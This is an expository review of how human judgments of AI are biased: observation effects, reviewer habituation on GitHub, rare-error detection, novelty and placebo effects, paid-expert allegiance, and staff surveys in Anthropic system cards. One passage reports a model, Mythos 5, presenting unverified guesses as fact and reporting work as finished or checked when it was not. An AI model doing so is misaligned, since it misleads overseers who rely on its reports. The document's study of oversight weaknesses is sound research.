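Almog recruited 220 people on Prolific to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. After giving a first answer, they saw the answer recommended by an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to that answer. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer was correct in one randomly chosen round. Everyone finished with a short video call in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew from the start that he would also review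 how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviewing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with them | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Almog found no sign that people in the reviewed group tried harder. Their first answers were no better, and they took no longer. They did turn down help more often, and by Almog's rough calculation, the answers they kept when they did so were right only about a quarter of the time.

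Almog made all the calls himself and knew which group each person was in, but the participants had finished the task before they met him, so his manner could not have caused the difference. The instructions might have caused it, because participants who read that a researcher would examine their AI use may have suspected that he disapproved of it. That would make the difference partly a demand effect, which Almog accepts because he wanted to measure how people respond to being judged. In an exploratory analysis, only non-white participants responded to the treatment, but the groups were small, so that finding needs to be replicated.

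The same reluctance could make people look like better overseers. The AI in Almog's study was usually right, so ignoring it lowered accuracy. But in a study of whether people catch an assistant's mistakes, participants who want to look independent would also reject more of its wrong answers, and the researchers would underestimate how readily people accept those answers when nobody is watching.

The effect of being observed was steady across all 50 rounds in Almog's study, but it faded among the Tanzanian doctors after a dozen patients. This may be because Almog's participants still had the review ahead of them, while the doctors gradually learned that the observer would do nothing. If so, the effect may last a whole session when researchers promise to discuss each participant's performance afterwards.

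### Months of review

People who review AI output at work do it for months, usually without a researcher beside them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss software. Reviewers there can approve a proposed change, comment on it or ask for corrections. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

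Reviewers approved 27.9% of the proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The proposals did not get smaller, and reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all four of the main AI agents were updated during the year. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers still read every line. They reply that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date. But experience and date are hard to separate because every reviewer gains experience as the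 months pass, and reviewers may also learn to give the agent better instructions. The data show that reviewers approved more and commented less, but not that they missed more faults.

Users' accounts make habituation more plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI agents said repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Several didn't notice they had stopped paying attention until an output surprised them. Participants also checked more when the stakes were high, so some of the reduction in checking was a sensible use of time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide what to permit an agent to do, adds that people may approve repeatedly because of fatigue or deadlines, not necessarily because they trust the agent more.

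*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. Counting only approvals would therefore underestimate how closely these users supervise.

### Rare errors

Most outputs of a good AI system are correct, and the rarity of errors makes them harder for a reviewer to notice. Psychologists call people's declining ability to notice things during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that detection gets worse both as the watch lengthens and as the signal becomes rarer.

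*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) measured how the rarity of cancerous cells affects people's errors when they look for them in images of white blood cells. After some training, one group of students judged 12 blocks of 80 images, knowing that only 10% of the cells were cancerous. They missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Groups that saw more cancerous cells missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

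Adding reviewers did not help. If each person is right about a cancerous cell with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority's detection rate is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.489, the three-person majority misses about 51.7% of the cancerous cells, compared with 51.1% for one person. Misses in the students' data also increased as the researchers combined more judgments.

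The participants were students looking at cells, and a professional reading code may do better. But Epping and colleagues note that the same pattern appears in radiology and airport baggage screening. Missing a larger share of items when they are rare is also partly a reasonable response to the odds, since someone who called every cell healthy in the 10% condition would be right 90% of the time.

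How common people expect something to be depends on how often they have recently seen it. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People who received feedback on images with that same proportion missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the proportion among the unlabelled cells was still 20%.

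An oversight experiment can create the same expectation by accident. Researchers usually need many errors to get enough data from a short session. Recchia and colleagues' chatbot, for example, was wrong on one question in four. Participants who encounter an error every few minutes have good reason to keep looking for more, whereas the reviewer of a deployed system might see one error in several hundred outputs.

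### How much a short study may overstate vigilance

The Tanzanian figures give a rough estimate of how much a study's length matters. If observation at first makes a reviewer complete 13 percentage points more of her checks, and this increase shrinks linearly to zero by the 13th output, observation would raise her average by about eight points in a study with ten outputs and by less than one point in a study with 100. A longer study therefore removes most of an effect that fades, but not an effect like Almog's, which lasted as long as people expected a review.

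The estimate applies only where participants feel watched. A Prolific participant alone with a web page may hardly feel watched, and a recording probably affects people less than a person in the room. In *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a review of earlier studies, about 15% of participants changed their behaviour because of a camera.

But even an unwatched participant usually works for an hour or less, on new material with many errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists short artificial tasks among the reasons a result may not carry over to real work. If people catch 80% of an AI's errors in such a study, they will probably catch fewer after several months of mostly correct output. We can't estimate how many fewer from the Tanzanian and GitHub data, because neither includes a count of missed errors.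 A developer could measure the drop by continuing to test its reviewers on the job, with known errors hidden among the ordinary outputs at a realistic rate.

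## What happens when participants know who made the system or expect it to help?

People who try out a new technology often know that the person asking for their opinion built it. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much this knowledge changes people's answers. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India: 250 drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 students at an elite scientific institute.

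### Two identical phones

Each interview lasted two or three minutes. The interviewer showed the man two identical smartphones, said she was trying to improve video players, and pointed out which phone had "my new player". Both phones then played the same 21-second music clip, one after the other in random order. The man said which looked better, or that they looked the same, and gave his reasons.

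Of the 200 men in this version, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other one and 56 saw no difference. If nobody had cared whose player it was, about equal numbers would have preferred each phone.

Dell and colleagues also varied the interviewer. One had grown up in the neighbourhood and spoke Kannada, the local language. The other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers. White foreigners usually have high status in India. Drivers preferred the foreigner's phone by 35 to 7 and the local interviewer's by 19 to 9. Students, whose social status was close to both women's, preferred the interviewer's phone by 25 to 11 and 24 to 14. With 50 men in each group, the differences between the interviewers could have been due to chance.

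In another experiment, one of the phones played a visibly worse clip, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Some of the men heard that the interviewer had made the player on this phone, and others heard nothing about who had made either player.

| Participants | Who claimed the bad clip | Preferred the bad clip | Preferred the good clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
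| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The experiment shows that the drivers' strong preference for the better product disappeared. It doesn't show that they would reliably choose a worse one, because a split of 27 to 19 could be chance. If the strength of people's preferences follows a bell curve, the local interviewer shifted the drivers by about 1.0 standard deviation and the foreigner by about 1.5. The strong requests in de Quidt and colleagues' online economic tasks produced a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The foreigner's larger effect may have come from her status or from the presence of a second person, since her translator was always with her.

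Many of the men gave detailed reasons. One student said one clip had a better frame rate, though the two were identical, and another said the new version looked smoother wherever colours contrasted. Dell and colleagues took such comments as a sign that participants genuinely believed the interviewer's player was better. That is possible, since people can sincerely experience what they expect, as did the participants who tasted salt in distilled water. But a man who chose a phone out of politeness would also need to give a reason when the interviewer asked for one. A researcher reading the comments would find no hint of bias in either case.

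An online rater who never meets the developer will probably show much less of this bias. A contractor who tests a prototype on a video call with its designer is closer to the rickshaw drivers' position. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from any particular design and to collect facts where they can, because opinions are easy to influence.

### When performance changes too

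Demand effects can also distort measurements of what people do. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) challenges the common assumptions that automated experiments are immune to some of these biases and that cues about a study's purpose mainly affect opinions. In a typing study, the researchers led participants to believe they were evaluating a research-based keyboard. This belief improved both their typing performance and the experience they reported.

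The other experiment in the same paper was a thought experiment about body ownership, the illusion in virtual reality that a virtual body is one's own. Its design revealed the hypothesis, and participants gave the answers the hypothesis predicted even when they had not experienced the illusion. If a questionnaire can produce the expected pattern without the illusion, the pattern is poor evidence that anyone experienced it.

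Belief could plausibly affect typing performance, because a typist who cares about the result can concentrate harder or correct more mistakes. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, found something similar with an even smaller cue. They gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new".

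Up to 77% of participants preferred the version with the "new" label. They missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse, and their error rates were up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard, while speed changed less. The error reductions are relative, so someone who normally misses 50 targets in a thousand would miss about 45. The "up to" figures are the largest among several measures, and the typical effect was smaller. The label affected the judgments of people who were more at ease with new technology no less than it affected others'.

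The interviewers in Bangalore also called their player "new", so Ma and colleagues' results suggest that novelty explains some of the preference that Dell and colleagues attributed to the interviewer. Novelty doesn't explain why the foreign interviewer influenced the drivers more than the local one did, since both women used the same word.

Ma and colleagues found that participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher in quality than the other, although the two were identical. A rater who prefers one of two assistants may therefore score its individual answers more generously, and a researcher who collects many such scores would have less independent evidence than if each answer had been judged on its own.

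### Sham AI

Medical researchers separate a drug's effect from the effect of believing in it by giving some patients a pill with no active ingredient. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent with a nonexistent AI. Participants unscrambled letters to form words. The researchers told some of them that an AI was choosing puzzles of the right difficulty, either by tracking their errors or by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. In fact, the puzzles did not adapt and were no easier for these participants than for the others.

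The first experiment had 255 participants after exclusions, split into three groups (no AI, error-tracking AI and webcam AI). In the second, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI and 40 without it.

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a warning would remove the effect. Participants saw a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two similar letters it was, such as E or F. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace of the task to their stress. Half of the 64 participants read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance. The rest read that it had made performance worse, increased stress and was unreliable. All of them did the task both with the sham AI switched on and with it off.

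The most recent test, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. The mouse supposedly used AI to predict and correct their movements in one condition, and also responded to a sensor on the left wrist in another. The researchers staged a small fault during set-up to make the connection to the AI look real.

| Sham system | Did people expect to do better? | Opinion afterwards | Performance with and without the sham |
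|---|---|---|---|
| Error-tracking AI (Kosch and colleagues, first experiment) | Yes | Better | 71.1% and 70.6% of puzzles correct |
| Webcam AI (Kosch and colleagues, first experiment) | Not clearly | No better | 67.6% and 70.6% |
| Webcam AI (Kosch and colleagues, second experiment) | Yes | Better | 61.2% and 60.8% |
| Stress-reading AI (Kloft and colleagues) | Yes, even after a warning | Still thought they had done better with it | 90.1% and 89.4% of letters correct |
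| AI mouse (*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*) | Yes | No change in workload or usability ratings | No difference |

The descriptions usually raised expectations, but opinions afterwards improved in only some studies. Measured performance hardly changed. In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, people expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24 each time. On average, their forecast was accurate for the sham AI but too low for working alone. Judged by these forecasts alone, an AI that did nothing would have seemed to help people solve about three more puzzles.

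Participants who expected a larger benefit from the webcam AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28), which suggests that belief might affect performance for some people. But half of the participants used the AI second, after 40 puzzles of practice, which could have raised both their expectations and their scores.

Kloft and colleagues reported a small improvement in performance. Responses took 604 milliseconds on average with the sham AI and 611 without it, and the researchers estimated from a model of decision-making that people took in information faster with it. Practice had a larger effect, making responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the task than in the first. The evidence for the seven-millisecond difference is weaker than it looks, because the analysis assumed that the sham AI affected everyone's response times equally. The difference was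 0.12 standard deviations, and with 58 people a simple comparison of each person's two averages would not distinguish it from zero.

The mouse experiment might have missed a real effect, since the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect only medium-sized ones. It could easily have missed a reduction in errors as small as the one Ma and colleagues found. Together, these studies suggest that belief can make people somewhat more careful at tasks such as typing and pointing, but does little for tasks limited by ability, such as word puzzles.

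Oversight requires both effort and knowledge. A rater who believes in her assistant might search more carefully because the project seems worthwhile, but she won't know any more contract law. Her belief may also lead her to accept bad advice, a risk that none of the sham systems could reveal because they gave no advice. A judge who expects a chatbot to be right may check it less, and would then be less accurate on the questions where oversight is needed because the chatbot is wrong.

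### Labels on the same system or text

Telling people about an AI's motives can change how they see it. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told people that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then had them all talk to the same AI. Those who thought it was caring also considered it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. These are all participants' opinions, and some of the link may run the other way, because a pleasant conversation could persuade someone both that the AI cares and that it works well.

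The label "AI" can lower people's opinion of a system or its work. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* summarises an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people considered the same system more complex and competent when the researchers called it AI than when they called it a computer. For some uses, though, people also trusted it less and thought it less fair. In another experiment, people had a better opinion of stories they believed a human had written. Kloft and colleagues cite a similar result for art, in which people rated AI-made works lower when they knew an AI had made them.

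Raters who know which work came from an AI would favour the AI in some comparisons and the human in others. Suppose a study asks whether an AI's critique of an essay is as useful as an expert's, and labels each critique with its author. The ratings would reflect both the quality of the critiques and the raters' views on AI, and the researchers couldn't predict the direction of the bias with much confidence. They can avoid most of the problem by removing the labels, although a rater may still recognise an AI's style.

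Researchers agree less on whether labels change how people use advice. Leffrang and Mueller, whom *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* also cites, found that calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions of it but not how they used its advice. Ma and colleagues describe a study by Olszewski in which giving an AI a more humanlike identity changed how often people agreed with the same recommendations. An oversight study that gives its assistant a name and a face could therefore measure a different level of trust from one that shows plain text.

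None of these experiments labeled the output with a developer's name. A famous name might raise ratings, as the word "new" did, or lower them among people who dislike the company. Raters who work for the developer also have their own reasons to care how the output is rated.

### Why a chat participant usually can't be blinded

The sham systems worked because participants couldn't tell whether an AI was really helping them, for example by picking their next puzzle. But a chatbot has to reply, and people would soon notice if its replies were useless, while a chatbot that gave useful replies wouldn't be a sham. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised report of their interviews with people who run uplift studies, describes a partial remedy. Researchers can keep the people who score the work from knowing who had the AI. This prevents favouritism in the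 scoring but doesn't change the participants' own expectations.

The missing sham condition can be written into the arithmetic. Let A(x, y) be people's average accuracy, where x is the help they have and y is the help they believe they have. An uplift study measures

A(AI, AI) − A(none, none)

which equals

[A(AI, AI) − A(none, AI)] + [A(none, AI) − A(none, none)]

The first bracket is what the AI adds for people who believe they have it, and the second is what the belief adds by itself. To separate them, researchers need A(none, AI), the accuracy of people who wrongly believe an AI is helping them. Kosch and colleagues measured this for word puzzles and found that the second bracket was close to zero. Researchers usually can't create that condition in a chat study.

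Suppose participants are 70% accurate without an AI and 78% accurate with one. If expecting the AI to help would by itself raise accuracy to 72%, the AI contributes six of the eight points. If that expectation would instead make people relax and lower their accuracy to 67%, the AI contributes eleven points and the expectation takes away three. The measured gain is eight points in both cases.

Researchers could instead give everyone the real AI and describe it to half of them in discouraging terms. They would need to ask participants what they expect, because the two descriptions may leave both groups with nearly the same belief. Kloft and colleagues' warning barely lowered expectations. In their online follow-up with 90 people, even those who had to show that they understood the warning still expected to do better and work faster with the AI, although they no longer expected more correct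 answers.

Blinding is easier when both arms have an AI. Participants can use different models through the same chat window, or versions of an assistant that differ in a way they don't know about. Everyone then starts with similar expectations, at least until some notice that their AI is good or bad. Studies often used no such control even where one was possible. When Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research, they found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham one.

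Paskov and colleagues say the central choice when blinding is impossible is whether to treat participants' expectations as a confound (an unwanted influence to minimise) or as part of how people really use AI. A developer measuring how much its new model can contribute to code review should treat enthusiasm for the model as a confound. A hospital estimating how many errors its staff will catch with an AI should treat their expectations as part of real use, because staff will also have them at work.

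If a study includes participants' expectations, they have to match those of the target users, just as motivation does. Participants who have just heard about an exciting new assistant are a poor guide to employees who have used it for six months and know its faults. Researchers can check for a match by asking both groups the same questions about what they expect.

Expectations also change from year to year. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that repeating a study with the same group six months later would give different results, partly because people would be more familiar with AI. If one study finds that an assistant adds five points and a later study finds eight, the AI may have improved, but the participants may also have learned to use it better or come to expect more from it. Asking about expectations in both studies would help show whether higher expectations are a plausible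 explanation.

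## How far does a stake in the result bend a judgment?

An employee may rate her own company's model higher than a stranger does because she has a stake in the result, because she knows the model better, or because she joined the company already admiring its work. Researchers can separate the effect of the stake from the other two by deciding at random who gets one.

### Experts hired by one side

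Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses. Lawyers look for psychologists and psychiatrists who are likely to support their case, so the two sides' experts would disagree even if being hired didn't affect anyone's judgment. The psychologist Daniel Murrie avoided this problem by deceiving experts about who had hired them, as the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

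In an experiment that Murrie and colleagues published in 2013, 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders from the same files. The researchers paid them all, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Everyone used two standard instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits, such as lack of remorse. The Static-99 estimates the risk of another sexual offence, mostly from recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions.

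Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On the 40-point PCL-R, the average difference was about three points in all three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, the same spread of scores without bias would produce such a gap in about a fifth of pairs.

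The difference was smaller on the Static-99, probably because a count of convictions leaves less room for interpretation than a judgment about remorse. Like demand effects, a stake in the result probably biases opinions of an AI more than it biases scores against an answer key.

"We were surprised by how easy it was to find this 'allegiance effect,'" Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. He added that most expert witnesses believe they are objective. The scores alone don't show whether the experts in his study believed their own scores or adjusted them to suit the side they thought was paying.

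### Auditors paid by the firms they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who could lose the business by reporting a violation. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants over two years. Each of these plants had a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent teams rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

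Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they inspected then reduced their emissions.

This effect is far larger than the one among forensic experts, but the experiment didn't isolate the stake. Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. An auditor who still wanted to please the plant might have reported honestly only because she feared a recheck.

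Most of the auditors' false readings must have been deliberate. The auditors could measure pollution correctly once it paid to do so, and honest mistakes would not cluster just under a legal limit.

### Paying people to be impartial

A stake can also affect a judgment without dishonesty. In deliberate shading, a person knows one answer and reports another, as the Gujarat auditors seem to have done. In selective search, she looks harder for evidence on the side she favours, or remembers more of it. In sincere bias, she weighs the same evidence more favourably and believes her conclusion. The remedy depends on which of these is happening, because a bonus for accuracy gives someone who is shading a reason to stop, but someone who is sincerely biased still wouldn't know what to correct.

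Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran two experiments to test whether people can drop a bias when they have an incentive to. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company called E-Settle and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller estimated the company's value, and each adviser either endorsed her client's figure or suggested changes.

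The advisers then wrote a private report that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as they could. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an adviser earned an extra $3 if her private valuation was within $3 million of theirs. If the advisers had slanted only their public reports, their private valuations should have been similar whichever side they worked for.

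| | Buyers' advisers | Sellers' advisers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: private valuation | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m |
| First experiment: advisers' own estimate of their bias | −$0.1m | +$0.9m | $1.0m |
| Second experiment: private valuation | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m |
| Second experiment: advisers' own estimate of their bias | −$0.6m | +$1.1m | $1.7m |

The gaps in private valuations are about 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the average valuation on each side was too far from $14 million to earn the bonus. Advisers knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. They also judged their own accuracy poorly. In the second experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

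Money was not the main cause of the bias. In the first experiment, some advisers received a fixed fee, others a share of their client's gains, and others the chance of future business from the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between the groups, and even the advisers on a fixed fee favoured their own side. But each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A $3 bonus is also a weak incentive compared with a career.

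All the advisers had argued for one side before they tried to be neutral, and had read their client's valuation. They may have wanted to stay consistent, or may have found their own earlier arguments easiest to remember. If so, a rater who only owns shares in a developer might be easier to correct than one who has spent a month presenting its model to customers.

The private reports separate shading from the other two mechanisms, but they don't separate selective search from sincere bias. The advisers all had the same information, but they could notice different parts of it. In a 1995 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had people negotiate over a lawsuit, and told some which side they were on before they read the case and others after. Those who found out afterwards were less biased and settled more often. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people read, so an evaluator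 who learns which model is her employer's only after scoring the answers should be less biased than one who knows from the start.

Professional training does not reliably prevent a stake in the result from biasing judgment. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in each problem had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a difference of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. More experienced auditors answered no differently from newer ones.

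These auditors had good reasons to be careful, since their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". That heading was an obvious cue to the study's purpose and probably made both groups stricter. An imaginary client still affected their judgments, although the difference was only modestly significant and the groups' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ reliably. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

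### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

AI developers sometimes rely on the judgment of their own employees, who have a large stake in the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used staff surveys to help decide whether a model could do its researchers' jobs. It has done this in several system cards, which describe a new model and the tests the developer ran. Under Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher would have required extra precautions, including a written case that the company had dealt with the risks.

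| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 7 | None thought so | 15% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 2 said already, 3 said likely within three months, 11 said unlikely | 30% to 700%, median 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | About fourfold on average |

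The survey in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was very small, and its respondents all agreed. The survey for Opus 4.6 mattered much more. That model had passed most of the automated tests once used to show that a model was safely below the threshold, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on the survey. Staff contacted all five people who had called replacement likely or already possible. Anthropic reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In Anthropic's final count, none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold.

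The five had given some puzzling answers, such as predicting that the model could replace a researcher while reporting very little benefit from it themselves, so it was fair to ask what they meant. But the 11 people who gave the convenient answer may have misunderstood the question too, and nobody reported asking them again. If only the five were asked again, any corrections could move the total in only one direction.

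METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, saw the questionnaire and reported other problems in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out. The heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so if all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers.

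METR also learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question when contacted again. It had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. METR considered the survey poor evidence, but still thought the conclusion that the model posed very little risk of this kind was probably right. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's own position was awkward because its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the review.

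An employee's stake doesn't clearly favour one answer. Answering "no" to the question about replacement lets the company release its model with fewer obligations, and is also comforting to believe about one's own job. A high estimate of productivity makes the product look good. A researcher who worries about AI risk may want to warn people. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure among the staff. These pressures are plausible, but the survey can't show how strong they were, because everyone in it worked for the same company.

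For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not question survey respondents again, although it suspected that doing so would have lowered the survey numbers. The survey mattered less this time. The main evidence was Anthropic's experience of using the model every day, and the executive in charge of the company's safety policy made the final judgment. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgment.

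Anthropic also investigated early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. The company acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. For the next major model, Mythos 5, Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses for cases where the model fell short of a competent researcher. In 41 of them, the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it was not.

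These checks produced better evidence than a poll, because another person can examine a logged failure. But following up only the high-risk answers, investigating only the impressive claims and collecting only the failures all make a model look less capable. Selective search would produce this pattern even if everyone involved was honest. The collection of failures would have been balanced by a search for cases where Mythos 5 did better than a competent researcher.

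### Reported gains and measured ones

The fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview caused a dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) takes the number at face value to see what would follow. In that case AI would be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without it. The article proposes a rough formula in which research output depends on the speed of the staff, *s*, and on computing power, which stays fixed here:

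gain in AI research = s^0.55

About two thirds of AI progress comes from such research and the rest from larger training runs, so

gain in overall progress = ⅔ × s^0.55 + ⅓

With s = 4, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The article's guess is that staff work about 1.55 times as fast, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. An error in the survey answers could therefore be the difference between a modest improvement and one close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dangerous. The exponent is uncertain, and Anthropic's own estimate was lower. It thought overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that reaching double would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported.

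Part of the disagreement is about what the staff meant. Someone who says a task would have taken four times as long without AI may be right, but she might never have bothered to do that task without it. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and suggested that a third party run such surveys.

Nobody has published measurements of the same employees' productivity to compare with their estimates. The nearest evidence comes from elsewhere, including a METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR later told Anthropic, in an assessment published in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that it suspected the fourfold figure was too high.

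In March 2026, METR also surveyed people about their own work, and respondents estimated that AI was doubling the value of what they produced (METR, 2026). METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests that they had earlier findings about misjudged gains in mind. Knowing about the error may have helped them avoid it, or it may have led them to give the answer their employer's research would predict, which is another kind of stake.

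The Mythos 5.1 card contains a rare case where staff impressions can be compared with a score. Anthropic built a test called CoBench from real problems its engineers had already solved. A model receives the company's code, logs and messages from before the solution, and another AI compares the model's diagnosis with the cause the engineers found. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below the earlier Opus 5, although staff had the sense that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault, since Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner. That may be so, but the company would have had less reason to look for a fault if the score had matched staff impressions.

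CoBench has the advantage that its answers were fixed before the model attempted the problems. Anthropic also named a score, 85%, that it thought any model able to replace its researchers would reach. The company's judgment still affects the result because it chose the problems and the score, but an outsider can dispute a specific score more easily than an impression.

### Voters with a favourite

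Public leaderboards collect opinions from self-selected visitors. A visitor usually enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and combines the votes into a ranking. Most voters probably have no stake in the result, but some work for a developer, own its shares or like its products.

Hiding the names doesn't stop voters who recognise a model by its style, and anyone determined to find out can ask questions that particular models answer in distinctive ways. Suppose two models are equally good, and a share *f* of the votes comes from people who recognise one of them and always choose it. That model wins a proportion of the votes

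p = f + (1 − f)/2

Many leaderboards convert such proportions into points with a formula borrowed from chess:

difference in rating = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If 4% of the votes come from loyal fans, the favoured model wins 52% of the time and leads by about 14 points. If 10% do, it leads by about 35 points. Collecting more votes would not remove this lead. The true share of fan votes is hard to estimate because voters are usually anonymous, and rival groups of fans may partly cancel each other out.

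### The missing AI experiment and the case for insiders

No widely known AI study appears to have randomly assigned raters a stake in the result. Staff surveys and leaderboards show that people with a stake in the result supply judgments about AI, but not how much the stake changes those judgments. Researchers could measure this in a simple experiment by promising some raters a bonus if one of two models wins a comparison, promising others the same bonus if the other model wins, and giving a third group no stake.

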